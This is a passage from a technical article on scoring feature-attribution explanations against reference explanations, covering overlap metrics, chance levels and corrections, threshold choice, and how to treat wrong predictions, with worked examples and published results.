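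Even then, the result can depend on how SHAP makes its estimate. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, compared attributions with reference values on small generated tasks. They included KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which are two ways of approximating the same Shapley values. These are the mean squared errors for trained neural networks on four of the tasks (lower is better):

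| Task | KernelSHAP | LIME | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that interact | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| Features that cancel others out | 0.574 | 0.253 | 0.068 |
| Logical AND | 0.187 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Logical OR | 0.180 | 0.063 | 0.034 |

LIME did better than KernelSHAP and worse than Shapley value sampling on all four, although for the interacting features the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. If Lee and colleagues had tested only one of the two SHAP methods, their choice would have determined whether LIME looked better or worse than SHAP.

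In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) report the largest gap in LIME's favour. They used both methods to explain a logistic regression, a linear classifier that predicts whether homeowners will repay a line of credit. On average, LIME's top features matched 91.0% of the reference's top features, SHAP's matched 19.5%, and random ones matched 14.9%.

SHAP probably scored so low because it measures something different from the reference. The reference appears to rank features by their weights in the model, since explainers based on the model's gradient, which is proportional to the weights, scored 100%. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by how far the feature's value is from the average, so a feature with a large weight gets a small attribution if the homeowner's value is close to average. Another explainer that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value scored 20.5%,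 almost the same as SHAP. LIME estimates how strongly the output responds to each feature, which is much closer to the reference.

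## Other overlap scores, and the effect of length and chance

The top-k precision in Katakam's tests and the k-accuracy in the string experiments are the same calculation. Many other overlap scores differ from it only in how many features they count or in what they divide by. Four numbers are enough to define most of them:

- n, the number of features in the input
- m, the number of features in the reference explanation
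- k, the number of features that the explanation names
- h, the number of hits (named features that are in the reference)

### Scores for a set of features

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | h / k | Share of the named features that are in the reference |
| Recall at k | h / m | Share of the reference that the explanation names |
| F1 at k | 2h / (k + m) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
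| Intersection over union (IoU) | h / (k + m − h) | Features in both sets as a share of the features in either |

Precision and recall come from information retrieval, where they measure the quality of lists of search results. Li, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Edge-Type-Specific Interpretation in Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks*, use precision, recall and F1 at k to grade explanations of a model that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. For texts, where the features are words or parts of words (tokens), F1 is called token F1. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, credit this use to ERASER, a benchmark from 2020. The Dice coefficient, common in medical imaging, equals F1. IoU, or the Jaccard index, is a standard score in object detection. According to the DFKI catalogue, researchers have used IoU since 2013 to compare the highlighted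 part of an image with a box or outline around the object.

K-accuracy is precision at k computed only for correct positive predictions. Precision at k has no such restriction, so it can also score explanations of negative or wrong predictions if they have a reference explanation.

An invented example shows how the scores behave. An input has ten features, and the reference consists of features 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. An explainer ranks the features like this:

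| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Attribution | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| In the reference? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The scores depend on where we cut the list off:

| k | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
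|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Precision is perfect at k = 2, although the explanation leaves out three of the five reference features. Recall is perfect from k = 7 onwards, even if the explanation names every feature. F1 and IoU balance precision and recall, and both are highest at k = 7. They always rank explanations of the same input in the same order, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), which increases with F1.

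Once k is fixed, it matters little which of the four we choose. For a given input they then depend only on h, so they all agree on which of two explanations is better. Averages over many inputs can still disagree, because recall, F1 and IoU also depend on the size of the reference. In the data that Li and colleagues use, references range from about ten links in a network of drugs and cells to more than 10,000. If an explanation named 100 links and the reference had 10,000, recall could not exceed 0.01, even if every link were correct. (Li and colleagues define recall differently: they divide by the number of correct links among those the explainer returned.)

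### Scores for a ranking or a set of weights

Other scores use the explainer's whole output. Average precision takes the precision at each rank where a reference feature appears and averages these values over the reference. In the example, the reference features are at ranks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6 + 5/7) / 5 = 0.83

This is the usual way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), ERASER's score for explanations that give every token a weight.

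ROC AUC, which Yalcin and colleagues used to score their random forest on strings, can also be applied to features. It is the share of pairs, each with one feature in the reference and one outside it, in which the reference feature has the higher attribution. In the example, 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.80. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a software package that grades explanations of time series and includes both scores.

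The pointing game, from a 2018 paper on image explanations, checks only whether the feature with the highest attribution is in the reference. In this example it is, so the score is 1. The average score over many inputs is precision at k = 1.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced two more scores in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They explained a neural network's answers to questions about computer-drawn scenes. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", they used the sphere's pixels as the reference.

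Relevance rank accuracy is precision at k = m, so the explanation is always as long as the reference. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and in the example all three are 0.60.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the reference. In the example, that is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.70, since the attributions add up to 1. Some researchers instead report the share that falls outside the reference. Katakam, for example, reported the share that went to irrelevant features. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) calls this share the false positive attribution rate.

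Arras and colleagues argue that IoU favours explanations that cover the whole object, even though a classifier may need only part of it. Mass accuracy avoids this problem, because an explanation with all its weight on one pixel of the sphere scores 1. Rank accuracy avoids it only partly. It reaches 1 only if every pixel of the sphere ranks above every pixel outside it, so an explainer that correctly highlights one edge could still score below 1 because of how it ranks the rest.

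One weakness of mass accuracy is that it depends on the relative sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Squaring every attribution in the example leaves the ranking unchanged but raises mass accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. Arras and colleagues had to choose a transformation like this because their explainers gave each pixel three values, one per colour channel, and they needed a single positive number. They tried ten ways of combining the values and reported the best result for each explainer and score.

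Mass accuracy also depends on how large the reference is. For complicated questions that compare or count objects, Arras and colleagues saw no single way to define the relevant objects, so they built several references, each containing the previous one. For a given explanation, mass accuracy can only rise or stay the same as the reference grows.

All these scores treat the reference as an unweighted set of features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) instead uses a reference that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution. A grader can reduce such a reference to its top features, as Katakam did, or compare its numbers directly with the explanation's, using correlations or average errors.

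### Agreement between two explainers

If there is no reference, a second explainer can take its place in the formula. This gives the agreement score that Krishna and colleagues use, which they call feature agreement. They also define three stricter versions, which put conditions on the shared features:

| Score | Which shared features count |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | All of them |
| Rank agreement | Those with the same rank in both lists |
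| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign in both lists |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and the same sign |

These conditions reflect the interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 18 paid close attention to the order of the top features and 19 to whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One described two explanations of the same loan denial in which bankruptcy had opposite signs.

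Suppose a second explainer's top five features in the example are, in order, 2, 1, 5, 6 and 3, while the first explainer's were 1, 2, 5, 3 and 7. Four features are in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.80. Only feature 5 has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.20, and that feature is a mistake because it is not in the reference. If the second explainer gave feature 5 a negative attribution, sign agreement would be 0.60 and signed rank agreement would be 0.

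Krishna and colleagues add two scores for any group of features that a user cares about, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order. ROC AUC is similar, but it compares an explainer with a reference and counts only pairs with one feature inside the reference and one outside.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses these formulas and also makes agreement between explainers a goal of the model's training. Agreement is then even weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because the model was trained to produce it.

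The same formula can also compare two models or two runs of one explainer. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) applies it to pairs of neural networks that predict the same class and differ only in the randomness of their training. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reruns SHAP on the same model and input. In one example, a model denies a loan with high confidence, and two SHAP runs share none of their top three reasons.

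### What random choice would score

Suppose an explanation names k features at random. Each has probability m/n of being in the reference, so the average precision at k over many such explanations is also m/n. This chance level of k-accuracy depends on how much of the input the reference covers, but not on k.

The length does affect the lowest and highest possible scores. Only n − m features are outside the reference, so a longer explanation has to include some hits. And no explanation can have more than m hits:

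floor = max(0, k + m − n) / k

ceiling = min(k, m) / k

For the string 11000000, with the six zeros as the reference, the chance level is 0.75 and the lowest possible score at k = 6 is 4/6, or 0.67. Even the worst explainer can pick only two 1s, so its other four picks must be zeros.

In the ten-feature example, the chance level is 0.50 for every k:

| k | Floor | Precision in the example | Ceiling | Share of random explanations that do at least as well |
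|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

There are 252 ways to choose five features out of ten, and 126 of them include at least three from the reference. A precision of 0.60 is above the chance level, but half of all random five-feature explanations score at least that high. The perfect score at k = 1 is equally weak evidence, because half of all random one-feature explanations would also get it. The strongest evidence that this explainer does better than chance is at k = 7, where it has found all five reference features. Only one in twelve random seven-feature explanations would do so.

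An average score over many inputs is much more informative than the score of a single explanation. At k = 5, the precision of a random explanation has a standard deviation of 0.17. The average precision over 100 separate inputs of this kind has a standard deviation of 0.017, so an average of 0.60 would be six standard deviations above chance.

The other scores have chance levels too:

| Score | Chance level | In the example |
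|---|---|---|
| Recall at k | k/n | 0.50 at k = 5 |
| F1 at k | 2km / (n(k + m)) | 0.50 at k = 5 |
| Pointing game, rank accuracy, mass accuracy | m/n | 0.50 |
| ROC AUC | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | Somewhat above m/n | 0.61 |

Recall and F1 rise with k even if the explainer knows nothing. Average precision is the odd one out. Its chance level is often given as m/n, which is close enough for an image with thousands of pixels but not for a short list of features. The exact value is

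(m − 1)/(n − 1) + H × (n − m)/(n(n − 1)),

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A random order can put a reference feature first by luck, and average precision gives a lot of weight to the top of the list. The 0.83 in the example is therefore less impressive than it looks next to 0.50.

Agreement between explainers needs the same caution. Krishna and colleagues measured it with k = 5 on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. Two random lists of five features out of seven share 0.71 of their features on average, and always at least 0.60. Feature agreement on COMPAS tended to be higher than most of the other scores, at least partly because the chance level is so high. For news articles, they set k to 11, a quarter of the average text's length, so the chance level was only about 0.25. Two gradient-based explainers had a feature agreement of 0.61 on those articles, which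 is strong there but would be below chance on COMPAS.

Rank agreement has a chance level of 1/n, because two random orders put the same feature at a given rank with that probability. This is 0.14 for COMPAS and 0.05 for a credit dataset with 20 features, which may help explain why Krishna and colleagues found less rank agreement on the credit data. They suggest the number of features as a possible reason. They also found that rank agreement on COMPAS fell as k increased. Chance does not explain this, since 1/n does not depend on k. The explainers seem to have agreed more about the first features than about later ones.

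### The chance level in the string experiments

Yalcin and colleagues do not report the size of the references in their experiments, but we can work out a lower limit. Each reference contains the symbols from at least t + 1 uses of one terminal rule, where t is the threshold for a positive label (6 for strings of length 20 and 8 for longer ones):

| String length | Smallest reference if the rule writes one symbol | Chance level at least | Smallest reference if the rule writes two symbols | Chance level at least |
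|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 9 | 0.36 | 18 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 9 | 0.26 | 18 | 0.51 |

The length of the rules determines which half of the table applies. For the experiment that varied the number of strings, Yalcin and colleagues give a maximum of two symbols per rule but not the string length. For the other experiments, they give the string length but not the rule length. Rule length has no useful upper limit either, because a single rule could produce the whole string, and then every explanation would score 1.

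SHAP led LIME by 49% on the four-symbol strings of length 25. If that is relative to LIME's score, LIME probably averaged no more than about 0.67, because SHAP cannot score above 1. But if every rule had written two symbols, random choice would have averaged at least 0.72, and LIME would have done worse than chance. It seems more likely that many of the rules wrote a single symbol. Even so, the chance level was at least 0.36, and we can't tell how far above it LIME scored.

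### Correcting for chance

The simplest correction subtracts the chance level and rescales the result:

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

After correcting for chance, a perfect explanation still scores 1, a random one averages 0, and a negative score means the explanation did worse than chance. The ten-feature explanation falls from 0.60 to 0.20 at k = 5. The worst explanation of 11000000 falls from 0.67 to −0.33. In the OpenXAI comparison, where random features scored 14.9%, SHAP's score falls from 19.5% to 5%, while LIME's 91.0% hardly changes.

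If k is larger than m, the ceiling should replace the 1 in the denominator. At k = 7, the ten-feature explanation includes the entire reference, so it could not be any better. Its corrected score is 1 with the ceiling but only 0.43 with the formula above.

For a single input, the correction never changes which of two explanations scores higher, but it can greatly change the relative difference between them. Suppose SHAP averaged 0.82 in the string experiments and LIME 0.60, a lead of 37%. With a chance level of 0.30, the corrected scores would be 0.74 and 0.43, a lead of 73%. With a chance level of 0.55, they would be 0.60 and 0.11, and SHAP's score would be more than five times LIME's. The reported leads of 26%, 37% and 49% therefore aren't enough to tell whether SHAP's advantage was larger in one experiment than in another.

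Baer's package can correct both average precision and ROC AUC for prevalence (the share of the input that the reference covers), but Baer does not give the formula. For average precision, subtracting m/n and rescaling would turn the example's 0.83 into 0.65, while using the exact chance level of 0.61 instead would give 0.56. ROC AUC has a chance level of 0.50 at any prevalence, so it needs rescaling only if we want chance to be 0. The package also includes normalized attribution correspondence, which is the average attribution inside the reference, measured in standard deviations from the overall average. This score is 0.52 in the example. It already accounts for chance, since it would average 0 for random attributions.

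These formulas assume that a random explanation is equally likely to name any feature. Real attribution maps of images are often smooth or blocky, and some methods highlight certain parts of the image more than others. A grader can allow for this by making random maps of the same kind and scoring them the same way as the real ones. Han and Kim (2026) did this for heart ultrasounds in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, with average scores of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children.

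But beating random maps is weak evidence that an explainer works. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre of the image already does well in the pointing game. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compares explainers with a map that highlights only the centre. The explainer with the highest average precision scored 0.466, the random map 0.170 and the centre map 0.462. For smaller edits to the images, the explainer scored 0.200, the random map 0.060 and the centre map 0.175, so the explainer would again have looked successful if compared only with the random map.

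A map that traces the outlines of objects is another baseline that is hard to beat. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested guided backpropagation, an explainer whose maps are nearly the same whichever class it is explaining. In the pointing game, its highest-scoring pixel was on the object 84% of the time. The figure for Integrated Gradients, whose maps change much more with the class, was 71%, although that average covers an additional type of classifier. A high score in the pointing game may therefore mean only that the explainer can find objects.

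Two runs of one explainer, such as SHAP, on the same prediction should have a lot in common, so chance is also the wrong baseline for comparing them. Hwang and colleagues instead simulate pairs of rankings by disturbing a shared order to different degrees. They then count how many pairs of SHAP runs disagree more than the least disturbed simulations do on average. They stress that exceeding this threshold is descriptive and does not establish statistical significance or practical harm. The threshold makes their results easier to interpret, but it depends on how much disturbance they chose to simulate.

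### A fixed length or no threshold

A fixed k suits the way people use explanations. The data scientists in the interviews looked mainly at the top few features, and a score at k = 5 measures the features someone would see in a list of five. A fixed k also makes it fairer to compare explainers. If list lengths could vary, an explainer could get high precision by returning only the feature most likely to be correct, or high recall by returning nearly every feature.

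The drawback is that the score depends on the choice of k. In the ten-feature example, precision falls from 1.00 to 0.60 between k = 2 and k = 5 and then rises to 0.71 at k = 7, although the explainer stays the same. If references differ in size, the same k is too large for some inputs and too small for others. Apicella and colleagues make the choice less arbitrary by using several lengths, from 5% to 25% of the features. Setting the length as a percentage also makes the chance level of their agreement score equal to that percentage. Relevance rank accuracy sets k to the size of the reference. This solves the ceiling problem, but nobody knows the size of the reference when explaining a real prediction.

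Choosing the cut-off after seeing the scores is worse, because it raises the score expected by chance. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) uses IoU and Dice to compare explanations of heart recordings with experts' markings. Both metrics need a cut-off, and the study uses an "optimal threshold", which has this problem if it means the threshold with the highest score. In the ten-feature example, choosing the best cut-off raises IoU from 0.43 to 0.71. But an explainer that ranked all five wrong features first could still get 0.50 with a cut-off that includes all ten features.

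Average precision and ROC AUC need no cut-off and use more of the explainer's output. Of the 252 ways to distribute the five reference features over the ten ranks, only 19 (8%) give an AUC of at least 0.80, whereas half give a precision of at least 0.60 at k = 5. The full ranking is therefore much better evidence that the explainer in the example did not score well by chance.

However, these scores also count differences that no reader would notice. If feature 8, with an attribution of 0.05, dropped from seventh place to last, the top six features would stay the same, but AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.68. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, would fall only from 0.83 to 0.78. Ties are also a problem, because LIME often gives weights to only a few features, and the score then depends partly on how the grader orders the features with a weight of zero.

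The choice can decide which model comes out ahead. Muscato and colleagues trained two versions of a hate speech classifier on the same English posts. One learned from the words that most annotators had marked as reasons for the label, and the other from the words that any annotator had marked. They compared the models' own word weights with human markings:

| Score | Words marked by most annotators | Words marked by any annotator |
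|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.504 | 0.534 |
| IoU-F1 | 0.141 | 0.495 |
| AUPRC | 0.745 | 0.239 |

The two have nearly the same token F1. The second scores much higher on IoU-F1, which counts an explanation as a match only if its IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5, so a small difference in overlap can determine whether it matches. The first scores much higher on AUPRC, which has no threshold. Muscato and colleagues list reliance on fixed thresholds as a drawback of token F1 and IoU-F1. But AUPRC is not decisive either, because it scores a ranking that users don't see when they are shown only the highlighted words.

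When people will read an explanation as a short list, a fixed k near the length of that list is more relevant. Average precision or AUC is better for testing whether an explainer can separate reference features from the rest, especially when references vary in size. Reports should give the chance level alongside either kind of score and, for images, the score of a simple centre map as well.

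## What to do when the prediction is wrong

An overlap score is usually an average over many inputs, so the grader has to decide whether to include the inputs that the classifier got wrong. Researchers have handled this in four ways:

- Leave wrong predictions out. K-accuracy does this, and so does Katakam. According to the DFKI catalogue, a 2022 paper by Fan and others recommends grading a prediction only if it is both correct and sufficiently confident.
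- Grade every prediction in the same way, as Jia, Frank and colleagues did in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality* (2021).
- Combine the label and the explanation in one score, such as the joint F1 of the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA or the overall score of e-ViL, a benchmark that mixes images and text.
- Report right and wrong predictions separately, as Boggust, Hoover and colleagues did in *Shared Interest* (2021).

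### The case for leaving them out

In the string experiments, the reference lists the symbols that make a string positive. If the random forest calls a positive string negative, the explainer has to explain the negative prediction, but the reference contains no reasons for it. Suppose the forest calls 11000000 negative because of the two 1s. The reference for this string is the six zeros, so with k = 2, an explainer that correctly names the two 1s would score 0, while one that wrongly names two of the zeros would score 1. If the forest instead calls a negative string positive, there is no reference to grade against.

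The forest had some basis even for a wrong answer, and an explainer can describe it, so Yalcin and colleagues go too far when they call explanations of wrong predictions meaningless. Katakam gives a better reason for leaving these predictions out. The model may have used different features to reach a wrong answer, so a reference built from the true rule no longer matches what the model computed. An explainer that gives a lot of weight to irrelevant features on such an input may be right. Katakam therefore graded only the correctly predicted inputs, about 921, 851 and 840 of the 1,000 test inputs in the three tasks.

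Requiring predictions to be confident as well as correct would remove lucky guesses, such as a correct "positive" with a probability of 51%. Confidence can't replace the check for correctness, though. Katakam's networks had an average confidence of at least 0.93 in their wrong predictions, compared with 0.99 in their right ones.

The strength of the case depends on what the reference means. Boggust and colleagues describe a photograph labeled "moped" for which a classifier predicts "motor scooter". The evidence for either label should be inside the box around the vehicle, so it makes sense to check whether the explanation falls there. In another photograph labeled "moped", the classifier predicts "church", and the explanation highlights a church in the background. The overlap is low even though the explanation is probably accurate.

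A grader could also run the explainer on the true label instead of the predicted one. With two classes, as Katakam points out, a feature's SHAP attributions for the two labels have about the same magnitude, so if the grader ignores the sign, SHAP's top k features are the same for either label. The score would then show whether the classifier gave weight to the reference features, but not why it predicted the wrong label.

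### The case against

Errors are often the predictions people most want explained. One of the explainers in Lučić's thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), was applied to forecasting errors. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) add in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* that a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can show why the model erred, which helps with auditing and correcting it. K-accuracy doesn't measure how well an explainer does this. Grading explanations of errors against the reference for the true label may not help either, for the reasons above. Faithfulness tests are better suited to measuring it.

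Leaving out wrong predictions also removes only some of the classifier's faults, because a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons, as the one for newsgroup posts was. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained two networks on images of handwritten digits with a coloured square added to the corner. The colour always matched the digit in the first network's training images and was random in the second's. On test images where the colour matched, the first network got 99.6% right and the second 98.1%, so a grader who kept only correct predictions would keep almost all of them. But the most important pixel was on the digit in 4.8% of the images for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second.

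The 4.8% was probably not caused by an error in the explainer. When Bang and colleagues made the colours random, the network trained on matching colours fell to 46.1% accuracy, so it had been relying on the square. Checking the label therefore only partly separates the explainer's mistakes from the classifier's.

### An example with two classifiers

A further problem arises when the aim is to compare classifiers, because each one is then graded on different inputs. Suppose there are 100 positive inputs and one explainer. Classifier A gets 90 inputs right, with an average overlap of 0.70 on those 90. Classifier B gets 60 right, with an average overlap of 0.80. The winner depends on the rule:

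| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All predictions, if overlap on errors averages 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| All predictions, with errors counting as 0 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

B scores higher if we leave out the inputs each model gets wrong, even though B gets four times as many wrong. The 60 inputs left for B may be the easy ones.

To test this, we could compare the classifiers only on inputs that both got right. Suppose A was right on all of B's 60 inputs and on 30 more. If A's average overlap is 0.40 on the extra 30, its overall average of 0.70 means it averages 0.85 on the shared 60, since (60 × 0.85 + 30 × 0.40) / 90 = 0.70. A then beats B's 0.80 on the same inputs. But if the extra 30 are no harder to explain than the rest, A averages 0.70 on the shared inputs and B still scores higher. The two tie on the shared inputs if A averages 0.50 on the extra 30.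 We could not tell from the published averages alone which classifier scores higher on the shared inputs.

Comparing classifiers only on inputs they all get right is fair, but it uses less of the data as classifiers are added. Jia and colleagues compared seven networks whose accuracy on bird images ranged from 49.5% to 76.5%. All seven could have been right on at most 49.5% of the images, and on only 7% if their errors were independent. The remaining images would also tend to be the easiest.

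This doesn't affect comparisons of explainers on the same classifier, because every explainer is scored on the same correct predictions. SHAP's lead over LIME on the strings therefore doesn't come from a difference in inputs. The correlations of 0.62 and 0.46 between classification and k-accuracy are more likely to be affected, because they compare different forests. If a weak forest classified only the easy strings correctly, leaving out the others would raise its k-accuracy, and the true correlations could be stronger than these figures.

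### Scores that combine label and explanation

Counting errors as 0 gives the same result as multiplying accuracy by the average overlap on correct predictions: 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 for A and 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 for B. The overall score in e-ViL is a similar product, but its explanations are sentences that people rate. In HotpotQA, a model must give an answer and the sentences that support it. The joint F1 multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the supporting sentences, does the same for recall, and then computes F1 from the two products. A completely wrong answer therefore scores 0, however good the supporting sentences are.

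Jia and colleagues add instead of multiplying:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × explanation quality

The user chooses the weight α, which is between 0 and 1. If α = 0.5 and we use the averages for correct predictions as the explanation quality, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.70. B scores higher only if α is below 0.25.

A combined score is useful for choosing a classifier that gives right answers for the right reasons. It is less useful for finding out what went wrong, since a product of 0.63 could come from 90% accuracy with an overlap of 0.70 or from 70% accuracy with an overlap of 0.90. It also adds no information for comparing explainers on a single classifier, because every explainer's average overlap is multiplied by the same accuracy.

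Jia and colleagues tested whether their weighted score could help choose between versions of a network. They used 534 photographs, some of which show kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and saved 50 versions of each network during training. They picked the version with the highest score on 10% of the photographs and measured its accuracy on another 70%, averaging over ten random splits. For six of the seven networks, the best weight gave higher accuracy than choosing by accuracy alone, but the gain was always less than one percentage point. They also picked the best weight after seeing the test results, which makes the gain look larger than a user could expect. Choosing by explanation quality alone was risky, and lowered one network's accuracy from 82.2% to 76.9%.

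### Accuracy and explanation quality across models

Jia and colleagues also tested whether more accurate models have better explanations. They applied four explainers to the seven networks and scored each explanation by ROC AUC against boxes around the birds or outlines of the trees that experts had drawn. Each network's explanation quality is its average over all test images, whether the prediction was right or wrong. These are the correlations between accuracy and explanation quality across the seven networks:

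| Explainer | Bird images | Tree images |
|---|---|---|
| Guided GradCAM | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Saliency | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| GradientShap | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| BackPropagation | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Jia and colleagues call this strong support for a link, but it comes from only seven networks. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations does. The bird results also depend on one network, AlexNet, which had by far the lowest accuracy and usually the lowest explanation quality. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores range from −0.52 to 0.15. On the tree images, the least accurate network got 100 of the 108 test images right and the most accurate got 106, so the correlations depend on a handful of images.

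Over 50 rounds of training, accuracy and explanation quality were positively correlated for every network and every explainer, with correlations of up to 0.97. This does not show that either one affects the other, because two quantities that both improve with training will be correlated anyway.

Bang and colleagues averaged overlap over all the validation images for each of 195 ImageNet classifiers. They found that accurate models can have low overlap and inaccurate ones can have high overlap. The scores also depended heavily on the explainer, with IoU ranging from 0 to 0.2 for one and from 0.1 to 0.6 for another.

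Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, varied accuracy directly by training on smaller and smaller parts of 25 datasets. Feature rankings became more stable as accuracy rose. This is better evidence that accuracy matters, but only for stability. The true rankings were unknown, and a stable ranking can still be wrong.

From their correlations, Jia and colleagues conclude that models tend to be right when their explanations are good. That is a claim about individual predictions, and a correlation across models can't establish it. In this invented example, two pairs of models have the same averages for different reasons:

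| | Accuracy | Overlap when right | Overlap when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, model A | 90% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Pair 1, model B | 60% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Pair 2, model A | 90% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Pair 2, model B | 60% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In pair 1, overlap is lower on errors, and model B's average is lower only because it makes more errors. In pair 2, the more accurate model has better explanations overall, but the quality of an explanation doesn't indicate whether that particular prediction is right. Jia and colleagues would get the same correlation from either pair. K-accuracy would be equal for the models in pair 1 and different for those in pair 2. A grader has to report overlap separately for right and wrong predictions to tell the two situations apart.

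### Reporting right and wrong predictions separately

Boggust and colleagues calculate precision, recall and IoU for each explanation and combine them with whether the prediction was right. This gives eight patterns:

| Overlap with the reference | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
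| High recall, low precision | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

For example, a classifier that recognises a tractor from its tyre alone shows the "sufficient subset" pattern, and one that recognises a snowmobile from the rider's helmet shows "sufficient context". The photograph of the moped and the church is a "distractor". The photograph that the classifier labels "motor scooter" is a "confuser", which in this case points to an ambiguous label.

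The names are accurate only if the explanation describes the model correctly. In the photograph examples, LIME picked the five image regions that most supported the prediction, but a high score for the tyre does not prove that the model would have made the same prediction from the tyre alone. Boggust and colleagues treat the fidelity of explainers as a separate question.

A dermatologist reviewed these patterns for a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. The reference was the outline of the lesion. In some of the correct predictions with low IoU, the classifier relied on artifacts that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. The dermatologist could accept a few such cases, but after seeing how many there were, said, "I would discard the model." An average over correct predictions would have included these images without showing what they had in common.

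The dermatologist was less worried by explanations that included skin around the lesion, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. Those explanations have lower precision, but the reference may be wrong. A researcher who used the same method on beer reviews looked at correct predictions whose explanations missed the reference altogether, and also found incomplete or incorrect annotations. Each session involved only one person, so the sessions show that the patterns can be useful, but not how often they are.

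Two studies from 2026 split right and wrong predictions in the same way, but measured faithfulness instead of overlap.

Teofili and colleagues asked three language models whether pairs of records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing. The models also had to score how much each part of the records contributed to the answer. To test these scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts and measured how quickly performance fell, as the area under a curve. A smaller area means a more faithful explanation. This table shows the average area for correct predictions minus the average for wrong ones:

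| Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, plain instructions | −0.471 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | −0.480 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ten worked examples | −0.090 |
| ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1, all instructions | −0.05 to 0 |
| Separate explainers, all models | About 0 |

By this measure, Claude's explanations were much more faithful when its answer was right, unless it had seen worked examples. The gap is very large, given that the models' own explanations had average areas of only about 0.13 to 0.32. Teofili and colleagues suggest that hard cases may cause both wrong answers and less coherent explanations. A grader who left out wrong predictions would miss this weakness in Claude's explanations.

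But the size of the gap is uncertain. The curve tracks F1, and Teofili and colleagues don't say how they calculated F1 for wrong predictions. If they compared the model's answers with the true labels, F1 would start at 0 for these predictions. Removing the parts that misled the model could then raise F1, which would make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. The separate explainers show that a gap is not inevitable, although the same doubt applies to their scores.

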